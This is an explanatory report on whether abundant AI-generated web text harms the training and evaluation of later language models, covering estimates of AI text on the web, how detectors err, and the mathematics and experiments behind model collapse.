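# Does abundant low-value AI output degrade the training and oversight of later AI models?

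## What is the worry, and how are models trained and tested?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from existing text. People wrote almost all of that text until late 2022, but models now write a good deal of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about a quarter of the web pages open to automated collection contained text that a model had generated or edited. The public web is the largest source of text for training new models, so each generation now learns partly from the output of earlier ones.

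People worry that abundant low-value AI output could cause two problems. Later models may get worse because they learn from poorer material. People may also lose track of how good the models are, because AI output gets into the tests, human comparisons and expert reviews used to judge them. Either problem could occur without the other, so a model could get worse even while tests still measure it accurately.

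### How a language model learns

In the narrow technical sense, a language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. Text in other languages takes more tokens per word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens.

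Their running example is the phrase "so long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one of these words at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the phrase and predicts again. If it draws "all", the probabilities for the next word include 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your".

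During training, the model makes the same predictions on existing text, so the correct next token is always known. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, to raise the probability of that token. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss is the average penalty per token.

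If the real text continues "all the", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, for a penalty of 0.82, and "the" 0.77, for a penalty of 0.26. The loss is the average of the two penalties, 0.54. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, here 1.72, which corresponds to a choice among 1.72 equally likely tokens. If the text had continued "all your", the second penalty would have been 1.77, the loss 1.30 and the perplexity 3.66. To measure how well a model has learned, researchers compute these figures on text that it did not train on. The loss on that text is called test loss, and a lower value means that the model predicts that particular text better. A model could predict bland prose very well and still do badly on the tail, the rare words, facts and styles that also belong to human writing.

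Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next token in a huge corpus. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model gains knowledge as a by-product of prediction. To predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", it has to learn some arithmetic, and to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, it has to learn a fact about Virginia Woolf. It also learns errors and habits this way. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model trained on many sentences containing "The professor said that he" comes to associate professors with men.

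Developers need more text when they train models with more computing power. According to a rule that Jurafsky and Martin take from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a developer makes the best use of a given amount of computing power by scaling the number of parameters and the number of training tokens each with roughly its square root. With four times the computing power, a developer would therefore need about twice the text.

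Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries, describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as running the model's code or comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The report also finds that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. Recent progress therefore depends less on the quality of raw web text than progress did in 2022.

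### Where the text comes from

European law now requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest bracket on the official form. The sources are fairly typical of the industry: the Common Crawl archive, datasets from the code-sharing site GitHub and the data-sharing site Hugging Face, commercially licensed collections, the company's own web crawl from March 2024 to July 2026, conversations that users allowed it to use, printed material it acquired, and text generated by other models.

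Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages, and a new one appears about once a month. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) warns against treating the archive as the entire web, or even a representative sample. The crawler favors sites that many other sites link to, English dominates, and Facebook and the *New York Times* block it from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl also curates as little as possible, on principle. It keeps hate speech, for instance, so that researchers can study it. Developers therefore train on filtered versions, and whoever does the filtering has to decide which pages are useful.

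A developer could avoid nearly all AI-written text by using only crawls from before 2022, but the model would know nothing of the laws, programming tools and events of the years since. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and users want it to be recent. Anthropic gives a cutoff of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 in that model's *System Card* (2026). A later cutoff brings in newer pages, which are the ones that models may have written.

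How much AI text ends up in a particular model is mostly a trade secret. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades the European summaries, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders can't tell which pages they used. The lab's running scoreboard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives its best marks to small open projects such as the French developer Pleias, and mostly Cs and Ds to the large companies. Outsiders can measure the AI share of the public web but can only guess at its share of the training corpus for most leading models.

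### How people judge models

The most common test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a question from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam: what does "a" + "ab" produce in the programming language Python? The answer is "aab". Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports more than thirty tests of ability, in areas including software repair, organic chemistry and legal work.

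Because a raw score means little on its own, evaluators compare it with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. Every claim that a model has reached "expert level" depends on such a baseline. For qualities with no answer key, such as clarity or tact, developers pay people to compare answers. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms for this and for safety testing. The preferences that measure one model can also train the next, in which case a bad rating harms both the measurement and the training. Specialists also examine models directly. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 itself, and had outside groups such as METR, an independent evaluator, run others. Outside the laboratories, journal referees and software maintainers review the work submitted to them, which is increasingly written with a model's help. Finally, AI judges are models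 that grade the output of other models. They are cheap enough to grade everything, but they introduce their own errors.

Oversight here means people's ability to measure and check what models do, by any of these methods. The word often covers more, such as the power to stop a system, but the worry about AI output is about measurement.

Tests of AI models were imperfect even before AI output became abundant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform on tests and how they perform in real use. It attributes the gap to outdated tests, narrow tasks, and contamination, which is the presence of test questions in training data. Only contamination has much to do with a flood of AI output, so a misleading score is not by itself evidence of one. Developers sometimes recognize a test's weaknesses themselves. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1,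 a less restricted configuration of Fable 5.1 for vetted users, could run a campaign to manipulate opinion. The version it tested had no safeguards. The company considered the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people instead of real targets.

### What counts as low-value AI output

Low-value AI output is popularly called "slop". Merriam-Webster chose the word as its word of the year for 2025 and defines it as low-quality digital content produced "usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that a formal boundary exists, but they describe three features that typical cases share: slop looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort to make than the same thing would have taken without AI, and people can produce it in bulk.

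For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people with backgrounds in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and sorted the replies under usefulness, accuracy and style. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and answers to search queries. The editors mostly agreed on which passages were bad, but hardly agreed on which whole documents were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for each pair of editors. Kappa tends to be low for labels that people apply rarely, but a statistic that allows for this reached only 0.21. Capable AI models could not identify slop reliably either, and Shaib and colleagues note that text by people can also read as slop.

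Professional editors cannot agree on which AI output is low-value, so this report defines it by how it was produced. Low-value AI output is text or code that somebody generated with little effort and published with little or no checking. The definition includes a fluent product page that nobody read before it went online, but not an article that a model drafted and an editor corrected. A finished page doesn't show how much checking it had. Software can estimate only whether a model wrote it, so a count of AI-written pages gives at best an upper limit on the number of low-value ones.

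Some scholars object to the contempt in the word "slop". Kommers and colleagues argue that slop meets real demand for content too specialized for anyone to produce by hand. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) cites critics of that view, who point to hidden social harms and damage to creative communities. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because a song about somebody's dog can delight the owner and still be useless as training data.

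Two other things often go by the same name. The first is training data that developers make with models on purpose. Synthetic data means any training data that a model produced, including pages that a crawler picked up by accident, but developers who make it deliberately can choose the source, the subject and the checks. In distillation, for example, a weaker "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have built highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Whether distillation works and whether unsorted web text does harm are separate questions, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

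The other worry is good work that arrives faster than people can review it. Suppose models send a volunteer software project two hundred correct fixes in a week, and its one maintainer has time to read ten. A later model could safely learn from this code, but the maintainer no longer knows what is in the project and has no way to spot a faulty fix when one comes.

### Two chains of cause and effect

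For AI output to make later models worse, each link of what may be called the training chain has to hold:

1. AI-written text makes up a substantial part of what developers collect.
2. Much of it gets past the filters that developers apply before training.
3. It is worse to learn from than the text they would otherwise have used, for instance because it repeats errors or leaves out the tail.
4. The damage appears at the proportions found in real corpora, with plenty of human text still in the mix.
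5. Post-training and deliberately made data do not repair it.

Model collapse is the worsening of models over generations of training on earlier models' output. Unlike a one-time loss of quality, it also requires each damaged model to supply enough of its successor's training data for the damage to build up.

The oversight chain has different links:

1. AI output gets into the means of measurement. Test questions, or rewordings of them, turn up in training data; people whom researchers hire for a baseline or a rating hand in a chatbot's answers; AI-written submissions fill the reviewers' queue.
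2. It changes the result. A score rises without any matching rise in ability, a "human" baseline partly measures a model, or reviewers pass work that they would have rejected with more time.
3. Evaluators fail to notice, or notice and cannot correct for it.
4. No other check makes up for the loss, such as a secret set of questions or a program that verifies proofs.

AI text can degrade training only if it is worse to learn from than the text it replaces, but it can degrade oversight even when it is good. An excellent chatbot answer ruins a human baseline as thoroughly as a bad one does, and polished writing can make a reviewer's work harder. *Science or Slop?* (2026) looks for faults that polished writing hides in scientific papers. It pairs each AI-generated paper with a human-written one on the same kind of problem and counts faults such as sections and figures that the rest of the paper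 never mentions. A referee has to read the whole paper to find these.

The training and oversight problems can also combine. Researchers often measure decline in models by test loss on text they have set aside. If earlier models wrote some of that text, a new model that has drifted toward their style will predict it better, so its decline will look like progress.

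## How much text on the web is now written by AI?

AI has written or helped write about a quarter of the web pages that contain a fair amount of text, and a third to a half of new English ones. These shares are much lower than the European police agency Europol predicted in 2022, when it estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

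### The share of all pages

The estimate of a quarter comes from Visokay and colleagues, who drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They sampled about 20,000 domains (such as wordpress.org) from each release and picked pages at random within each domain. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words, because detectors of AI text do badly on shorter text. This length limit leaves 58% of what Common Crawl captures.

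They put the share at 23.6% for August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. They took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases, and their detector flagged 10% of the July 2026 sample. Many of the pages in that sample are older than ChatGPT, which was released on November 30, 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the detector flagged 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random selection.

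### The share of new pages

In the first half of 2025, a detector classified about 35% of newly archived English web pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, according to *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month and taking no more than one from any site. The detector judged each page by its longest paragraph, which had to contain at least 100 words. Some pages may have been online for years before the archive first saved them, which would make the 35% figure too low for pages that are really new.

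The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study of 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl by the marketing company Graphite. Graphite ran each article through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. The share of mainly AI-generated articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. A year later it was 49.9%.

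Graphite suspects growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found little sign of such a penalty on Bing. In the top 20 results for 10,000 how-to queries, sites whose prose is mostly AI-written had a median rank of 12, against 11 for other sites. Graphite's search findings are about Google and ChatGPT, so both could be right.

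The AI-written share of all pages can rise even while the share of new articles stays level. As long as half of new articles are AI-written and fewer than half of existing pages are, each new batch raises the overall share. This effect should weaken as the overall share approaches half, so it doesn't by itself explain why growth nearly doubled. Graphite counts only articles, and the pages it leaves out, such as business home pages and product descriptions, may account for some of the acceleration.

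### How detectors work and err

All these figures depend on software that guesses from the wording whether a model wrote a text. The detector Binoculars relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, because text that one model wrote tends to be easy for another to predict. An unusual prompt can make a model write something unpredictable, so Binoculars uses a pair of models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how poorly one model predicts the other's guesses. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text. The method tends to flag famous human texts that models have memorized. This led He and Govindan to misclassify a site that hosts the Bible.

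The company Pangram instead trains classifiers on labeled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing. Bestvater and colleagues used the company's free classifier, Open Pangram, and Dolezal and colleagues used a commercial one. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on every page and also ran Binoculars, as a second check, on pages containing English. The two detectors differ most on texts that people wrote together with a model, of which Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%.

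Visokay and colleagues measured how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing by running them on pages from before 2022, when AI text was so rare online that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered within domains, so site templates probably triggered the detector more than the prose did. On benchmarks, it caught only 72% of AI-generated text in English and 36% in other languages.

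Text from newer models is harder to detect. In 2025, He and Govindan's method, which is based on Binoculars, detected nearly all the sites they had made with Wix's AI site builder. In September 2026, after Wix had overhauled the builder, the method detected none of 67 new sites built with it. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified a sample of 660 new Wix posts and 660 pages from 2014, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

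He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. By their count, AI text dominates 20.9% of the English sites that Common Crawl first archived in early 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The share was 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and they suspect it fell afterward because text from newer models is harder to detect.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can work back from the flagged share to the true one. Sensitivity is the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags. Then:

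flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages, and that it catches 80% of pages containing AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human pages. The true share of pages containing AI text is then (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 11.4%. Out of 1,000 pages, 114 contain AI text, and the detector flags 91 of those plus 9 of the 886 human pages, for a total of 100. If it wrongly flagged 4.5% of human pages instead, the same 100 flags would imply a true share of about 7.3%.

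False positives matter even more for the bilingual pages. If 20% of these pages contained AI text and Open Pangram caught 80% of those, it would flag 38.8% of all bilingual pages, and more than half of the flags would be false. Bilingual pages make up a quarter of the web pages that Visokay and colleagues studied, so a large part of their total depends on correcting accurately for false positives.

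The correction can fix an estimated percentage, but it can't identify which flags are wrong. In an example from He and Govindan, AI text dominates 5% of sites and a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if the detector caught every AI-dominated site, about one in six of the sites it flagged would be human work.

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the correction, which estimates error rates and AI shares together for different kinds of page, but they can measure false positives on the web only for pages from before 2022. If a detector flags more pages after that, either AI text has spread or the detector is making more mistakes on human writing, and the flags look the same in both cases. They assume that error rates changed once, around the arrival of capable chatbots, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, different versions of their model estimated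 the AI share at 22.3% to 24.2%. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate vary between crawls, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. The pilot data fitted both assumptions about equally well.

The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent crawls, so the estimate rests almost entirely on Open Pangram. A quarter is still the best available figure for the web as a whole, but it is less certain than the published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. The rise itself is hardly in doubt, because other studies also found it. Pew Research Center found a similar trend with Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and Graphite found a steep increase with detectors from two other companies.

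### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counts | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, generated or edited by AI | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, written or substantially edited by AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
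| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site, generated or assisted by AI | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived English sites, mostly AI prose | First half of 2026 | 20.9% |

The estimates differ largely because of the age of the pages, since a count of all pages includes many from before ChatGPT. The unit counted also affects the results. Dolezal and colleagues count a site with 10,000 AI-written posts once, while Graphite could draw many articles from it.

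Studies also differ in what they count as AI text. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI, because a person may use a model to outline, draft or edit. Visokay and colleagues count edited pages, while Graphite counts an article only if most of its text is AI-written or AI-assisted. This difference may matter little in Graphite's sample, where Pangram reported AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles. However, Graphite did not test how well the detectors recognize AI drafts that a person has reworked.

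The hardest gap to explain is between the 10% and the 32.8% for English pages, because both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct their figure for detector errors, but with a false-positive rate of 1%, those errors would explain the whole gap only if the detector missed 72% of AI pages. Another reason for the gap is that Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text and removed menus and other boilerplate before running the detector. They calculate that without these steps it would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages, which is still more than 10%. Bestvater and colleagues also seem to have applied the detector more strictly, because it flagged about 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. A stricter setting would also miss more AI text.

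### Where AI text is most common

AI text is concentrated on obscure commercial sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which consists of a few hundred domains such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier, which holds 90% of domains and consists mostly of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

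The share was 29.5% on .com domains, 14.6% on .org and about 6% on .edu and .gov. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order but lower shares, from 9.4% on .com to about 1% on .edu and .gov. The share was nearly twice as high on English-only pages (32.8%) as on pages without English (17.0%). The figure for pages without English is uncertain because the detector does poorly in other languages. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under different assumptions about the detector's errors, still well below the English figure.

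He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 80% of sites that rely on AI text and on 60% of other sites. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its posts to a single invented author.

Older sites have changed too. Among 34,172 sites with dated pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had shifted clearly toward AI-like text. When He and Govindan shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% appeared to shift. Some owners had revived abandoned addresses. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

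### AI-typical wording

The spread of AI text also shows up in word and punctuation counts, which don't depend on AI detectors. In pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted features that models overuse. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and Oxford commas from 34 to 56. Use of a list of words that models favor, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", rose from 12 to 26. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

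These features spread at different times. Most of the rise in vocabulary came by early 2024, while em dashes became more common only from 2025, perhaps because newer models write differently. The earliest counts are the least reliable because few pages in the 2023 samples could have been dated after November 2022. People use all these features too, so the counts don't measure how many pages models wrote.

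### From web pages to training data

Even if a quarter of web pages count as AI text, the AI share of tokens in a training corpus can be higher or lower. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text is about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more as on pages under 150, so its share of words could be higher than its share of pages. But a page counts in full even if a model only edited it. Developers also filter the crawls, combine many years of them and add text from other sources, which may have a different AI share. Combining years alone can lower the share considerably. AI text dominated 7.3% of all the sites that He and Govindan sampled from 2020 to 2026, about a third of the figure for the newest sites.

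The egg articles are almost certainly low-value AI output, but not every flagged page is. Dolezal and colleagues tried to measure some aspects of quality. They scored how similar pages were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. AI pages averaged 0.070 and other pages 0.053, so AI pages resembled one another more, though both groups were very diverse. AI pages were also about twice as positive in tone. To test accuracy, the researchers had a model extract factual claims and asked 50 people to check them. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims, but with only 33 monthly samples, the test could easily have missed a modest increase.

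## What is model collapse, and how does it happen?

The best-known argument that AI text makes later models worse concerns model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), after first calling the effect "model dementia". *Nature* published a revised version in July 2024 under the title *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and most of the later debate stems from that paper.

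In the basic experiment, researchers train a model on human data, use it to generate a new dataset, train a second model on that dataset, and repeat. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of decline. In early collapse, the models lose information about the tail of the data distribution, where rare cases lie. In late collapse, they converge on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variety.

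In their general formula, each new dataset can mix output of the newest model (with share α), data from the previous generation (β) and original human data (γ). They derive their mathematical results with β and γ set to zero, so each model learns only from its predecessor's output. The article first printed this condition as α and γ equal to zero, which would have excluded the newest model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fixed the error in an *Author Correction* (2025), which changed none of the results.

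### Three sources of error

The main source of error is the limited size of every dataset, and only an infinite sample would avoid it. A finite sample never reproduces the proportions of its source exactly, and it may miss rare items.

Models are also limited in what they can represent. Suppose the original data are numbers that cluster around −4 and 4, and the model can represent only a single bell curve. The best fit is a wide curve centered on 0, so the model's most likely output is a number close to 0, which is rare in the original data. Without other sources of error, this error happens only once, because a second model of the same kind can reproduce the first model's bell curve perfectly.

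Finally, the learning procedure can introduce error. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training algorithm may favor some solutions over others, or it may minimize not quite the right quantity. The 2023 version had no separate category for this error.

The errors compound because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes. If a model wrongly gives a high probability to something that never occurs in the real data, its output will contain made-up examples, and the next model will learn from them as if they were real. But errors can also offset each other. Gilestro measured both effects in small networks in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that generated sequences spread some probability over items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than they would have from sampling error alone, though they also kept producing spurious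 items. A network that generated images concentrated on the most common kinds and collapsed faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

### How a rare word disappears

Sampling error is enough to cause collapse even if the model is otherwise perfect. Suppose a model only copies word frequencies, and a rare word makes up one in 1,000 words of the original text. The model generates 1,000 words at random, and the next model learns from those. Each draw misses the rare word with probability 0.999, so the chance that all 1,000 draws miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If they all miss it, the next model gives the word a frequency of zero and never generates it, so no later model can learn it.

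The word has a 37% chance of being missing from the first generated sample, a 37% chance of occurring once, an 18% chance of occurring twice and an 8% chance of occurring more often. Its average count is still exactly one, so the process is not biased against it. But the count fluctuates from generation to generation, and a word can recover from any count except zero. By the tenth generation, the chance that the word is gone has risen to about 84%.

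If the loop runs long enough, only one word is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the last one left equals its original frequency. The rare word therefore disappears in 999 runs out of 1,000 and is the only word left in the remaining one, so its average frequency across runs stays at one in 1,000.

Biologists call this process genetic drift. In a small population, a rare gene variant can disappear by chance even if it is harmless. Riis shows in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) that the word-copying model is mathematically identical to the standard model of drift. Gilestro compares the process to rare surnames dying out in small villages.

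Drift also explains why the tail disappears first. One measure of diversity is the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are different. With samples of *n* words, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. For samples of 1,000 words, that is a fall of 0.1% a generation, so diversity would take almost 700 generations to halve. Most of the rarest words would be gone long before then. A measure of overall diversity could therefore remain high even when early collapse was well advanced.

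Frequent words are unlikely to disappear. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove that the time before a word is forgotten grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, a word that occurred 100 times has less than one chance in 20,000 of disappearing within ten generations. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words would occur about 15 billion times in a corpus as large as Llama 3.1's. But the rarest items in a larger corpus are still at risk. An item expected to occur once in the next sample has about a 37% chance of being missing from it, whether the sample holds a thousand words or a trillion.

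Unlike a model that simply copies frequencies, a real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a word can come back after a generation without it. Riis argues that the loss then takes a different form. He studied models that predict a word from the few words before it and fall back on a shorter context when the longer one is missing from their training data. In such models, an unusual phrase loses its supporting context before the individual words disappear, and the output becomes more generic while remaining fluent. To illustrate this, he ran ten generations on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, and the rare three-word sequences gradually vanished.

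### How a bell curve narrows and drifts

The other standard example concerns quantities that vary by degree. The original data follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, where the variance measures how widely the numbers spread. Each generation works as follows:

1. Draw 100 numbers from the current curve.
2. Compute their mean and variance, using the standard formula that is correct on average.
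3. Use these two figures to draw a new curve, and start again.

Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. The factor averages exactly 1, so the expected variance stays at 1. But the factor is typically about 14% above or below 1, and equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance, a loss of about 1% per generation. After 300 generations, the typical variance is 0.99^300, or about 5% of the original.

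The average variance differs from that of a typical run because the variance grows in a few runs. After 300 generations, about one run in nine has a larger variance than it started with, and about one in fifty has more than seven times as much. These few runs keep the average at 1. As the loop continues, they become rarer and their variances more extreme, and eventually the variance of every run shrinks toward zero. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs with samples of 100, and the spread went to zero in all of them.

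The mean, by contrast, drifts. The average of 100 numbers misses the curve's true center by about a tenth of the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The next generation starts from that wrong center and adds its own error, and nothing pulls the mean back to 0. Averaged over many runs, the squared distance from 0 grows by 0.01 a generation, so it reaches 3 after 300 generations and keeps growing without limit.

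Yet in any single run the mean eventually settles, because its steps get smaller as the curve narrows. A typical run ends as a narrow spike a little less than one original standard deviation from 0. The average distance from 0 across runs can still grow forever, because the rare runs with an enormous variance also take enormous steps and end up very far away.

The variance falls more slowly with larger samples. With *n* numbers in each generation, the typical variance shrinks by a fraction of about 1/*n* per generation. With a million numbers instead of 100, it would take about three million generations to fall to 5% of its starting value.

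### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125M. It has 125 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many. They fine-tuned the already trained model on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens.

To make the training data for the next generation, they cut wikitext2 into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The continuations formed a new dataset the same size as the original. A perfect model would have reproduced wikitext2. They then fine-tuned the next model on the continuations and repeated the process through generation 9. They ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

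Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2's test text. Fine-tuning on the real articles brought this down to 34. Shumailov and colleagues then compared two conditions:

- **No original data.** The models trained for five passes through each dataset, and the later generations saw no real articles in training. The article puts the loss at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the first model was already at 34, this presumably means an increase of that size, to somewhere between 54 and 62.
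- **10% of the original data.** The models trained for ten passes, and each generation also saw a random tenth of the real articles. The damage was minor. In the 2023 version, the scale of the chart for these runs only goes up to 42.

The number of training passes changed along with the data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. Even without original data, the later models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125M did before fine-tuning, so they had learned something useful from generated text.

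The first model, trained on real articles, also scored the text that later models generated. Over the generations, it assigned a high probability to more and more of this text, which suggests that the output was becoming blander. But a growing minority of passages were so improbable that the first model would never have generated them.

In one famous example, the prompt was a passage about who designed English church towers before 1360. The first model, generation 0, already made factual errors. Its continuation was fluent but muddled remarks about Revival architecture, including an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". Generation 1 placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, generation 5 wrote a list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), which reports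 a similar experiment, used the larger OPT-350M to avoid "excessive noise" over the generations.

Much of the later output consisted of repeated phrases. To find out whether repetition caused the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalized the models for repeating themselves. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original. Repetition was therefore not the whole problem, but the penalty forced the models to use less suitable words, so the test can't show how much repetition contributed.

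The way the models generated text probably worsened the collapse. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities preserves rare words on average. Shumailov and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. After "so long and thanks for", the word "that" has a probability of 0.08, so random drawing would sometimes produce it, but beam search would almost never do so. The experiment therefore combined sampling error with a strong preference for common wording, and that preference is absent from the mathematical examples.

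*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) compared six ways of generating text over ten generations. Beam search and a method that always takes the most probable token caused the worst collapse, but the researchers dropped both from later experiments as unrealistic. Diversity still fell by 70% when words were drawn at random with a setting that favors probable words only slightly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search, though *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) used it to study collapse with OPT-125M and wikitext2.

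Other features of the experiment may have limited the damage. Fine-tuning changes a model only moderately, so each generation kept most of what OPT-125M had learned in pretraining. Every continuation also began from a real Wikipedia passage. In the 2023 version, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning revealed "only early signs of model collapse". They did not repeat the experiment with pretraining from scratch, citing the carbon emissions. Their results don't show how much a large model would lose if it learned everything from its predecessors' text.

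### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether OPT-125M collapsed depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers for *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) and found eight definitions, which they sorted into three families.

| Family | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Test loss gets worse | Test loss rises catastrophically |
| | Test loss rises at all compared with training on real data alone |
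| | Test loss grows without limit over the generations |
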